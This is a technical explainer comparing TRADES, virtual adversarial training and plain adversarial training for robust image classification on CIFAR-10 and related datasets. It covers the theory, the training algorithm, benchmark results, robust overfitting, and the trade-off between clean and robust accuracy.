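Later theory limits what calibration can guarantee about robustness. A loss is consistent if minimising it also minimises the error. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) proves that no convex margin loss, including the hinge and logistic losses, is consistent for robust error. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) finds that many commonly used surrogate losses also lack guarantees in the adversarial setting. Neither result contradicts the TRADES bound, which relies on calibration only for the natural error. But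 the bound's validity does not prove that minimising it produces the most robust classifier.

### From the bound to the training loss

The loss that TRADES minimises for a classifier with many classes is

minimise over θ: the average of [ L(f(x), y) + β × the maximum over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here L is the cross-entropy, f(x) is now the full list of class probabilities, and β = 1/λ is the robustness weight. The first term rewards correct predictions on unaltered inputs, and the second penalises predictions that an attacker can shift.

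Several steps from the theorem to this loss are unproven. Zhang and colleagues drop ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and rely on λ to compensate roughly. In the theorem, λ sits inside φ and the penalty always has a weight of 1, while in the training loss 1/λ multiplies the whole penalty. Both theorems cover only two classes. Cross-entropy is also calibrated for more classes, but Zhang and colleagues call the extension a heuristic. They also call it a heuristic to solve the problem by alternating gradient steps, in which PGD finds a good perturbation that may not be the worst one. The theory therefore explains why the loss has two terms, but only experiments can show whether it works.

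The paper writes the penalty as a cross-entropy, but software may use the KL divergence instead, as the attack library Torchattacks does in its version of the TRADES search. The cross-entropy between two predictions is their KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, which measures how uncertain that prediction is. The entropy does not depend on x′, so both versions have the same worst perturbation. They differ in the weight update, where minimising the cross-entropy also makes clean predictions more confident.

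### The algorithm

For each batch of images, training proceeds as follows. The settings in brackets are those for CIFAR-10.

1. Read a batch of images and their labels (128 images).
2. Copy each image x to x′ and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every value.
3. Compute the gradient of L(f(x), f(x′)) with respect to x′. This is the direction in which the prediction moves furthest from the clean one.
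4. Move every value of x′ by a fixed step in the direction given by the sign of its gradient (0.007, or about 1.8 levels out of 255).
5. Pull x′ back into the permitted region around x (ε = 0.031, or about 7.9 levels).
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a set number of rounds (ten).
7. Update the weights by one gradient step on L(f(x), y) + β L(f(x), f(x′)), averaged over the batch.
8. Go on to the next batch until training ends (100 passes through the training set).

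Step 2 is essential for the same reason as the random start in VAT. The gradient is zero at x′ = x, so PGD started there would never move. Plain adversarial training can start at x because the gradient of the loss on the true label is usually nonzero there.

A displacement of 0.001 is enough because step 4 uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient produces a full step.

The search doesn't use the label, so the penalty can use unlabelled images, as in VAT. In the weight update, VAT treats the clean prediction as a fixed target, while the gradient in step 7 acts on both predictions, so TRADES can also close the gap by moving the clean prediction. This is one way TRADES can lose clean accuracy, because a confident, correct prediction becomes less confident when the model can't make the nearby prediction match it.

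Adversarial logit pairing, a slightly older method, also compares the two outputs, but it penalises the ℓ2 distance between them and uses the true label to search for the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues consider the ℓ2 distance a weakness because their theory does not cover it.

### The penalty in numbers

For the two-input classifier from the earlier sections, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker lower the probability of the correct class from 0.8 to 0.665. The penalty is

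KL = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.665) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.335) = 0.045

The clean loss is 0.223 and the penalty is 0.045, so the TRADES loss is 0.223 + 0.045 = 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.223 + 6 × 0.045 = 0.49 at β = 6. The weighted penalty is a sixth of the total at β = 1 and more than half at β = 6. Plain adversarial training has a loss of 0.408 on the same input.

The search can miss this maximum. As with VAT, the random start sends the search away from the decision boundary about half the time in this example, and PGD then ends at a probability of 0.890, where the penalty is only 0.034. Deep networks with ten classes have more directions to search, but the search still does not take into account which direction leads to an error. Zhang and colleagues expect a more exhaustive search to give a better defence.

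The example also shows that β affects confidence as well as the position of the decision boundary. Doubling both weights and the constant leaves every decision and error rate the same, but the clean loss falls to 0.061 and the penalty rises to 0.083. At β = 1 the total drops from 0.27 to 0.14, so training would move towards the more confident classifier. At β = 6 the total rises from 0.49 to 0.56, so training would move away from it. A network trained with a large β should therefore give less confident predictions, even where its decisions are the same.

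### How β exchanges clean accuracy for robust accuracy

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. The last two columns of this table, calculated from their results, compare each row with the one above it.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Robust points gained per clean point lost | Share of attacked inputs above which the step pays |
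|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – | – |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 4.2 | 19% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 | 34% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 | 49% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 0.6 | 61% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.3 | 75% |

When β is small, increasing it raises robust accuracy much more than it lowers clean accuracy. Going from β = 0.1 to β = 0.2 gained 11.18 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.75 points of clean accuracy, a ratio of more than six to one. Between β = 2 and β = 3 the ratio is about one to one, and beyond that the loss is larger than the gain. The last increase in β gained only 0.39 points of robust accuracy, which may be noise, since the paper gives margins of ±0.19 and ±0.33 for the two robust figures. The same step lowered clean accuracy by 1.18 points, far more than the margins.

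The error decomposition shows the same trade-off. As β rose from 0.1 to 5, natural error grew from 8.69% to 18.28%, and boundary error fell from 64.78% to 31.08%.

The best β depends on how often attacks occur. If a share a of inputs comes from an attacker who uses the full budget, overall accuracy is (1 − a) times clean accuracy plus a times robust accuracy. Raising β from 1 to 2 improves this average once about a third of inputs are attacks, but raising it from 4 to 5 improves it only once three quarters are. The average counts all errors equally, so it is the wrong measure for someone who expects few attacks but fears their consequences.

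Zhang and colleagues recommend values from 1 to 10 and used 1 and 6 in their main experiments.

### The original comparison with plain adversarial training

The main CIFAR-10 results come from WRN-34-10, a much larger network with the architecture Mądry and colleagues had used. The attack was again 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
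| Plain adversarial training, published result | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| Plain adversarial training, rerun by Zhang and colleagues | 85.49% | 47.66% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

At β = 1, TRADES had 1.3 points higher clean accuracy and 2.1 points higher robust accuracy than the published result for plain adversarial training. At β = 6, its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower than that result and its robust accuracy was 9.6 points higher. Compared with ordinary training, TRADES lost 6.7 points of clean accuracy at β = 1 and 10.4 points at β = 6.

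The same experiments include a method from a 2016 paper by Zheng and colleagues, which penalises differences between the prediction on an image and the prediction on a copy with random noise added. It resembles the control in the VAT experiments. Its clean accuracy was 94.64% and its robust accuracy was 0.15%. Random perturbations had improved clean accuracy in the VAT experiments, but they gave almost no protection against PGD. Only penalties based on a search for harmful perturbations made models resistant to attack.

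Some of the other attacks in the paper were too weak to be informative. Under the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, for example, the β = 1 model scored 84.03% and the β = 6 model 81.24%, the reverse of their order under PGD. When an attack seldom succeeds, accuracy under it mostly reflects clean accuracy, which is higher for the β = 1 model.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the β = 1 model with perturbations computed on other networks. Its accuracy was 87.60% against perturbations from an ordinary network and 70.14% against those from one trained with standard adversarial training. Both are well above the 49.14% under direct attack, as expected if the model's gradients are informative.

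TRADES also won the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions. The contest used Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and attackers saw only the predicted labels. Defences were scored by the average ℓ2 size of the smallest perturbation that caused a misclassification, and TRADES beat the runner-up by 11.41%.

### What stronger attacks found

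The PGD figures are now of historical interest. Zhang, Yu and colleagues published the β = 6 model and invited others to attack it, and their list of results shows how far the measured robust accuracy fell:

| Attack | Date | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | January 2019 | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | January 2019 | 56.43% |
| FAB | June 2019 | 53.44% |
| MultiTargeted | October 2019 | 53.07% |
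| AutoAttack | 2020 | 53.08% |
| EWR-PGD | December 2020 | 52.92% |

Fifty times as many PGD steps lowered the 56% robust accuracy by only 0.18 points, but a better loss lowered it much further. In Croce and Hein's tests, accuracy under their improved PGD was 55.28% with the cross-entropy loss and 53.10% with a loss based on score differences that targeted each wrong class in turn. The listed attacks have removed only another 0.15 points since October 2019, so the true value is probably not far below 53%, although no proof rules out a much lower one.

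TRADES keeps most of its lead over the original plain model under AutoAttack. That model, released by Mądry and colleagues, has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%, so TRADES leads by 9.0 points in robust accuracy, compared with 9.6 under PGD. TRADES has 2.2 points more natural error and 11.3 points less boundary error. Its robust accuracy was measured with a budget of 0.031, slightly below 8/255, which helps it a little.

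The trade-off was much smaller on MNIST. Raising β from 0.1 to 5 at a budget of 0.1 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because digits are easier to classify. At the usual, larger budget of 0.3, TRADES and plain adversarial training had almost the same robust accuracy under PGD, at 96.07% and 96.01%.

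AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of TRADES on MNIST to 92.83%. Its strongest single component was Square Attack, which lowered accuracy to 92.97%, compared with about 93.6% for both gradient attacks. A gradient-free attack beating gradient attacks is one of the warning signs of gradient masking, though the 0.6-point margin suggests a mild case.

The two methods in the original CIFAR-10 comparison differed in more than their loss, a weakness that testing with stronger attacks can't reveal. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* notes that the TRADES code stops training soon after the learning rate drops, before the network overfits to the attacks it trains on. It also found that small changes in other settings, such as weight decay, could shift robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Plain adversarial training with early stopping later reached 85.34% clean and 53.42% robust accuracy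 on the RobustBench leaderboard, slightly above the TRADES model on both, although with a network twice as wide. A good part of TRADES's 9-point lead may therefore come from the training recipe rather than the loss.

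## How do virtual adversarial training, TRADES and plain adversarial training compare under the same attack?

On CIFAR-10, TRADES is about one to two percentage points more robust than plain adversarial training and one to three points less accurate on clean images when researchers train both with equal care. In the original comparison, its lead in robust accuracy was about nine points. There is less evidence on virtual adversarial training. Two studies from 2019 attacked adapted versions of it, and both versions were less robust than other methods that used the same unlabelled images.

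### The three losses side by side

Write p(x) for the class probabilities that a network gives to an input x, p_y(x) for the probability of the true class, and p̂(x) for the same probabilities treated as a constant in the weight update. For one labelled image, the methods minimise:

- Plain adversarial training: −ln p_y(x + δ)
- VAT: −ln p_y(x) + α KL( p̂(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )
- TRADES: −ln p_y(x) + β KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

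In each case δ is the perturbation that the method's search finds.

| | Plain adversarial training | VAT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target for the perturbed prediction | True label | Clean prediction | Clean prediction |
| Is the clean prediction fixed in the penalty's gradient? | Not applicable | Yes | No |
| Budget on CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, tuned for clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 0.031 |
| Search | 7 to 10 PGD steps | 1 power iteration | 10 PGD steps |
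| Needs labels for | Search and weight update | Classification term only | Classification term only |
| Weight on the penalty | Not applicable | 1 | 1 or 6 |

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the TRADES paper's formula for the penalty treats the perturbed prediction as the label, while the released code uses the clean prediction, as VAT does. For the two-input classifier from the earlier sections, the two versions give penalties of 0.050 and 0.045, so the choice matters little there.

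The choice of target matters most when the network is wrong. Suppose it misclassifies a clean image, giving the true class a probability of 0.3. Plain adversarial training still pulls that class's probability on the attacked image towards 1, whereas the VAT and TRADES penalties pull it towards 0.3. With VAT and TRADES, only the separate classification term corrects the mistake.

Four of the changes in the table turn VAT into TRADES: the search, the budget, the gradient through the clean prediction and the weight on the penalty. The search and the budget should matter most for robustness, because they determine which perturbations the network learns to resist. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A network that is smooth only within a small ℓ2 distance has therefore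 not been trained against most of the perturbations available to an ℓ∞ attacker.

Training with fewer than seven search steps also often leads to gradient masking unless the trainer takes special care, according to *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020).

Letting the gradient act on the clean prediction mainly affects confidence. In the two-input example, the clean score is 1.386 (a probability of 0.8), and the ℓ∞ attack lowers it to 0.686 (a probability of 0.665). The derivatives show how strongly each term pushes on the scores:

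- The classification term pushes the clean score up with a strength of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
- The TRADES penalty pushes the clean score down with a strength of β × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.386 − 0.686) = 0.112β.
- The penalties of both methods push the attacked score up, with a strength of 0.8 − 0.665 = 0.135 times their weight.

At β = 1 the net push on the clean score is upwards. At β = 6 the downward push is 0.67, more than three times the upward one, so the penalty makes the network less confident on the clean image. VAT's fixed target removes this downward push. (Both scores depend on the same weights, so an actual update is a compromise between all these pushes.)

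### VAT-style training with half a million unlabelled images

Carmon and colleagues asked whether unlabelled images can make a network more robust. They took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. To choose them, they removed near-copies of test images and then used a classifier to pick the 50,000 images that best fitted each class. Many of the images picked as frogs or deer showed neither animal.

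They compared two ways of using these images:

- **VAT-style training** applies the TRADES penalty directly to the unlabelled images, with the network's current prediction as the target.
- **Robust self-training** first trains an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled images. That classifier, which has a clean accuracy of 96.0%, gives each unlabelled image a fixed pseudo-label. A new network then trains on all 550,000 images with the full TRADES loss, as if the pseudo-labels were true.

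Both used β = 6 and ten PGD steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The experiment therefore tests how VAT uses unlabelled data, but not VAT's own method of finding adversarial perturbations.

Carmon and colleagues then attacked the networks with 40 PGD steps and five random restarts. All three networks in this table use the WRN-28-10 architecture. The last two columns, calculated from their results, split the errors under attack as in the TRADES theory.

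| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labelled images only | 84.5% | 54.1% | 15.5% | 30.4% |
| VAT-style, with unlabelled images | 83.2% | 56.5% | 16.8% | 26.7% |
| Robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% | 10.3% | 27.2% |

VAT-style training gained 2.4 points of robust accuracy over TRADES without the extra images and lost 1.3 points of clean accuracy. The released TRADES model, a slightly larger network, scored 55.4% robust accuracy under the same attack and 84.9% clean accuracy, so VAT-style training beat it by only 1.1 points in robust accuracy. Robust self-training beat the released model by 7.1 points in robust accuracy and 4.8 in clean accuracy.

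The two ways of using unlabelled images gave almost the same boundary error. Robust self-training did better because its natural error was 6.5 points lower.

Carmon and colleagues suggest two reasons why fixed pseudo-labels helped. First, the labels came from an ordinary classifier and were mostly right, so they trained the network directly to classify the images. Second, VAT-style training relies on the robust network's own predictions, which are less reliable because that network never becomes very accurate on clean images. The error split fits both explanations. Self-training also applies the classification term to eleven times as many images.

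VAT is often combined with a reward for confident predictions on unlabelled images, which is meant to stop the network from giving every class the same probability. This reward lowered both robust and clean accuracy. On a smaller network, VAT-style training without the reward had a robust accuracy of 53.6%, compared with 52.1% for training on labelled images alone. Raising the weight of the reward to 0.1, 0.6 and 3.0 lowered robust accuracy to 52.9%, 43.4% and 15.4%. Clean accuracy fell from 81.5% to 19.1%.

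Extra images alone do not make a model robust. When Carmon and colleagues used the same pseudo-labels in ordinary training, the model had 96.4% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

The extra images in SVHN, the house-number dataset, have true labels that can be compared with pseudo-labels. With a budget of 4/255, adding 531,000 pseudo-labelled images raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%. Using the true labels instead raised it to 86.4%, so nearly all the benefit came from the images themselves.

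The gain from robust self-training also holds under AutoAttack, a stronger test, where the CIFAR-10 model scores 59.53% and the released TRADES model scores 53.08%. Carmon and colleagues give no AutoAttack result for the VAT-style network.

### One search step against ten

In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) ran the closest test of VAT's low-compute search. They kept the labels of only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and treated up to 32,000 others as unlabelled. Their VAT baseline keeps the fixed target and the KL penalty, but because VAT's power iteration is designed for the ℓ2 norm, they replaced it with a single gradient step of size ε in the ℓ∞ norm.

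They compared this baseline with three versions of their own method, unsupervised adversarial training:

- The online version uses the same penalty as VAT but searches with ten PGD steps.
- The fixed-target version trains on pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier. It is nearly the same as robust self-training, but with the plain adversarial loss instead of the TRADES loss.
- The combined version adds both losses together.

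Their attack took 20 gradient steps with a budget of 8/255. The two approximate values below follow from the differences that they report.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Labelled images | Unlabelled images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method without unlabelled images | 4,000 | 0 | 32.5% |
| VAT, one step | 4,000 | 32,000 | about 39% |
| Online version, ten steps | 4,000 | 32,000 | about 45% |
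| Combined version | 4,000 | 32,000 | 54.1% |
| Adversarial training with all labels | 36,000 | 0 | 55.5% |

VAT with unlabelled images beat the methods that used only the 4,000 labels, including TRADES, so extra images helped more here than a stronger search on the labelled ones. But when the images were the same, ten search steps did 6.4 points better than one. On SVHN, with a much smaller perturbation budget of 0.01, the gap was only 1.6 points.

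Uesato and colleagues attribute the gap to the stronger search, but the number of steps may not be the only cause. Their online version also searches differently, by looking for a perturbation that lowers the score of the class the network currently predicts. This avoids the problem, seen in the two-input example, of a KL search starting in the wrong direction.

VAT's 39% may also be too high. An attack with twenty gradient steps is a fairly weak test, and training with a single step can mask gradients. The most robust network in the same study had 63.65% accuracy under this attack but 56.30% under MultiTargeted, which attacks each wrong class in turn. The paper gives no MultiTargeted result for VAT.

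Neither study attacked a network trained with VAT's original ℓ2 search. The TRADES paper cites VAT but leaves it out of its table of results. The closest method in that table adds random noise, and it gave almost no protection.

### Do the targets have to be accurate, or only fixed?

Uesato and colleagues also tested how much wrong pseudo-labels matter. They trained the labelling classifier on fewer and fewer images, which raised its error rate from 7% to 48%. Robust accuracy hardly changed up to an error rate of 23%. At 48%, their method was still 6.3 points better than training without unlabelled images. Ordinary training was much more sensitive to label errors, and its clean accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each additional point of label error.

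Accurate labels are therefore only part of why self-training works. A fixed label may also help because the network can't reduce its loss by changing the target, whereas a penalty based on the network's own predictions shrinks when those predictions become less confident. Fixed targets beat online ones on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images, but the two performed similarly on SVHN.

The studies disagree on whether VAT needs to hold the clean prediction constant within each update. Carmon and colleagues tried it both ways on a small network and found no difference. Uesato and colleagues found that the prediction had to be held constant on unlabelled images. When it wasn't, the network learned to give every unlabelled image equal probabilities for all classes, and its test accuracy stayed close to chance. Both versions worked on labelled images.

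The number of labels may explain this disagreement. Carmon and colleagues used all 50,000, while Uesato and colleagues mostly used 4,000, so the classification term does less to prevent such a collapse in their setting. Uesato and colleagues also say they checked this finding less carefully than their main results.

### Early stopping removes most of the original gap

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) changed the comparison between TRADES and plain adversarial training by examining when training stops. Longer runs rarely harm test accuracy in ordinary training, but in adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test set peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). It then falls, even as the network keeps improving on attacked training images. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

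They found it on every dataset they tried. These figures are for plain adversarial training under PGD:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

TRADES overfits too. When Rice and colleagues ran its training code to the end, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4%. The published TRADES result came from a network close to its peak, while Mądry and colleagues had run plain adversarial training for the full schedule.

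With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% accuracy under 20 PGD steps, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Under a slightly stronger version of the attack, the plain network reached 56.8% and TRADES 55.0%. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of nearly all recent improvements on plain adversarial training.

The stopping point was chosen using the test images, which can inflate a result. As a check, a smaller network was trained with 1,000 training images held out to decide when to stop. Its robust accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when the test set was used, so the bias was small.

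Other remedies for overfitting did not replace early stopping. When training ran to the end on the smaller network, the best settings for two kinds of weight penalty gave robust accuracies of 47.0% and 44.8%. Cutout, which hides part of each image, gave 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, gave 50.9%. Only adding the 500,000 pseudo-labelled images from Carmon and colleagues clearly improved on early stopping, raising the best robust accuracy to 59.8%. In that experiment, robust accuracy varied widely from one pass through the training data to the next, so it still mattered when training stopped.

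The same problem had already appeared in the two studies of unlabelled data. Carmon and colleagues could not reproduce the TRADES result until they stopped training early. Uesato and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training by about three points, mainly by switching to the shorter TRADES schedule.

### Weight decay matters more than the choice of loss

Stopping time is only one of the settings that differed between the two methods. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* compares the settings in more than 20 papers and finds them highly inconsistent. Two of the differences concern TRADES and the plain networks of Rice and colleagues:

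- **Weight decay** pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each update. TRADES used a strength of 0.0002, and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005.
- **Batch normalisation** rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and variance. During the search for perturbations, TRADES took these from running averages, while Rice and colleagues took them from the current batch.

The paper retrained both methods with the same settings and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. WRN-34-20 is twice as wide as WRN-34-10.

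| Network | Weight decay | Batch normalisation | Plain: clean / robust | TRADES: clean / robust | Robust lead of TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | Current batch | 86.14% / 48.72% | 84.50% / 50.94% | 2.2 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | Current batch | 86.07% / 52.19% | 84.04% / 53.83% | 1.6 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | Running averages | 87.38% / 51.93% | 85.48% / 53.80% | 1.9 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | Current batch | 86.73% / 49.03% | 84.50% / 51.18% | 2.2 |
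| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | Current batch | 86.97% / 53.26% | 85.87% / 54.22% | 1.0 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | Running averages | 87.62% / 53.14% | 86.43% / 54.39% | 1.3 |

TRADES has higher robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy than plain adversarial training in every row. But increasing weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 raised robust accuracy by about three to four points for both methods, more than switching to TRADES did in any row. Clean accuracy barely changed with weight decay, so a researcher who tracked only clean accuracy would not notice a poor setting.

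These results also explain how plain adversarial training came out ahead in the comparison by Rice and colleagues. With their settings, plain adversarial training has 86.07% clean accuracy and 52.19% robust accuracy, while TRADES with its original settings has 85.17% and 51.54%. When both methods use the stronger weight decay, TRADES regains the lead in robust accuracy.

Other training choices can matter as much. On ResNet-18, replacing the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) with Adam lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 44.04%. Label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels, raised robust accuracy by up to 0.7 points.

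### Separating the search from the training loss

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks to measure such factors one at a time. To compare losses, they trained every model with the WRN-28-10 architecture, ten PGD steps and a weight decay of 0.0005. They stopped every run at its best point on held-out images. Their final test combined the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack with MultiTargeted.

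| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean, with 500,000 extra images | Robust, with 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| MART | 80.51% | 51.93% | 90.45% | 58.25% |

TRADES had higher robust accuracy than plain adversarial training, by 1.1 points without the extra images and 1.0 with them, but its clean accuracy was 2.1 and 2.6 points lower, respectively. The plain results are averages over ten runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 points for robust accuracy, while the TRADES results come from the better of two runs. Using the better run favours TRADES slightly, but probably by too little to explain its lead in robust accuracy.

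MART, a later method that treats correctly and incorrectly classified images differently, had no consistent advantage. Gowal and colleagues found that it tends to cause moderate gradient masking. One large MART network had 71.08% accuracy under 20 PGD steps but 60.63% under their stronger attacks.

TRADES differs from plain adversarial training both in how it searches for perturbations and in what it does with them. Gowal and colleagues separated the two by combining each search with each training loss, without extra images:

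| Search maximises | Plain loss: clean / robust | TRADES loss: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with the true label | 84.85% / 50.80% | 83.01% / 52.76% |
| KL divergence from the clean prediction | 88.21% / 48.53% | 82.74% / 51.91% |

The TRADES loss gave higher robust accuracy with either search, by 2.0 and 3.4 points, so its advantage comes from the training loss, not from its search. Using the true label in the search helped both methods, which fits the earlier point that a search without labels can move away from the decision boundary. With the extra images, however, TRADES did slightly better with its own search (59.45% against 58.98%).

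Gowal and colleagues also tried a third search, which maximises the margin between the highest-scoring wrong class and the true one. Plain adversarial training with this search scored 54.72% under 40 PGD steps but 48.79% under the stronger attacks, a sign of gradient masking. Uesato and colleagues had trained against a similar margin loss, which may be one reason some of their gains shrank under stronger attacks. With all the CIFAR-10 labels and 200,000 unlabelled images, their combined method beat TRADES by 5.1 points under 20 gradient steps but by only 0.8 points under MultiTargeted.

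Other changes affected robust accuracy about as much as the choice of loss. Averaging the weights during training raised the plain network's robust accuracy by 1.4 points, and a different activation function added 0.8. The best networks in the study combined both changes with TRADES and a much larger architecture, and reached 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack, or 65.88% with extra training images.

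### Why the verdicts differ

Rice and colleagues concluded that plain adversarial training can match TRADES, and Gowal and colleagues explicitly disagreed. Besides the different weight decay, the strength of the attack explains much of this. Gowal and colleagues tested the same networks with a weaker attack, 40 steps of PGD, and with their stronger combination:

| Attack | Plain | TRADES | Plain, extra images | TRADES, extra images |
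|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps | 53.87% | 53.85% | 61.46% | 61.11% |
| Stronger combination | 50.80% | 51.91% | 58.41% | 59.45% |

Under PGD, the methods are tied when trained without extra images, and plain adversarial training is slightly ahead when extra images are used. TRADES leads only under the stronger attacks, which lower its robust accuracy less than that of plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues used PGD with 10 or 20 steps, so their test could easily have missed a lead of this size.

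Part of TRADES's remaining lead may reflect a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues trained plain networks with a perturbation budget of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 and still tested them at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose to 51.81%, almost matching the 51.91% for TRADES, and clean accuracy was 83.60%, compared with 82.74% for TRADES. With the extra images, the larger budget closed only about a third of the gap. TRADES did not gain in the same way from a larger training budget.

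Given the clean and robust accuracies Gowal and colleagues measured without extra images, TRADES makes fewer errors overall only if at least about two thirds of inputs are attacked with the full budget. Given the WRN-34-10 results for the stronger weight decay and running averages, the threshold is about half.

These comparisons date from 2020 and 2021. The best CIFAR-10 models have since reached about 75% robust accuracy using much larger networks and synthetic training images, so a gap of one or two points between the losses may not hold for them.

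## Must a robust classifier lose clean accuracy?

At the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, even the best robust networks are less accurate on clean images than standard networks, but nobody has proved that robustness to small perturbations must lower clean accuracy on photographs. Some researchers think the loss is inherent in the task, because an attacker can reverse some of the patterns that make a classifier accurate. Others blame small training sets and imperfect training, in which case the loss is avoidable. The evidence since 2020 mostly favours the second explanation, because extra training images have raised both clean and robust accuracy.

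### A task with a built-in cost

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier sees one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

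With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time, but averaging removes most of the noise. The average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. The average of the weak features then has a mean of −0.03y, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The attacker can't reverse the sign of the strong feature, because that would take a change of more than 1.

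A classifier that combines the two kinds of feature faces the same conflict. Out of 100 typical inputs, five have a strong feature that points to the wrong class. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes only one error, so it gets at least four of these five right, which is possible only by relying on the weak features over the strong one. Suppose an attacker now alters the other 95 inputs so that their weak features point to the wrong class while their strong feature stays right. They then look exactly like clean inputs of the other class with a misleading strong feature. The classifier again follows the weak features in at least four fifths of these cases, which now gives the wrong answer, so it gets at most 19 of the 95 right.

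Any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against a budget of 2η or more. For p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, 76% when it is 96%, and 95% when it is 95%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches 95% on both. Robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy by almost five points in this task, and more training data would not prevent this loss.

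The example's weakness is that the attack changes the most likely label. An observer who knew the exact distribution would also change their answer on the attacked inputs, much as the true class changes in the striped interval from the TRADES paper. The example does not show whether photographs behave this way. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST digits, where ordinary training gave weight even to weakly predictive features and adversarial training gave no weight to those below a threshold.

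### How far apart the classes are

If the loss of clean accuracy came from classes that overlap or nearly touch, images of different classes should lie close together relative to the size of the perturbation. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset, excluding a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

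| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget, so no perturbed image is within ε of two images with different labels.

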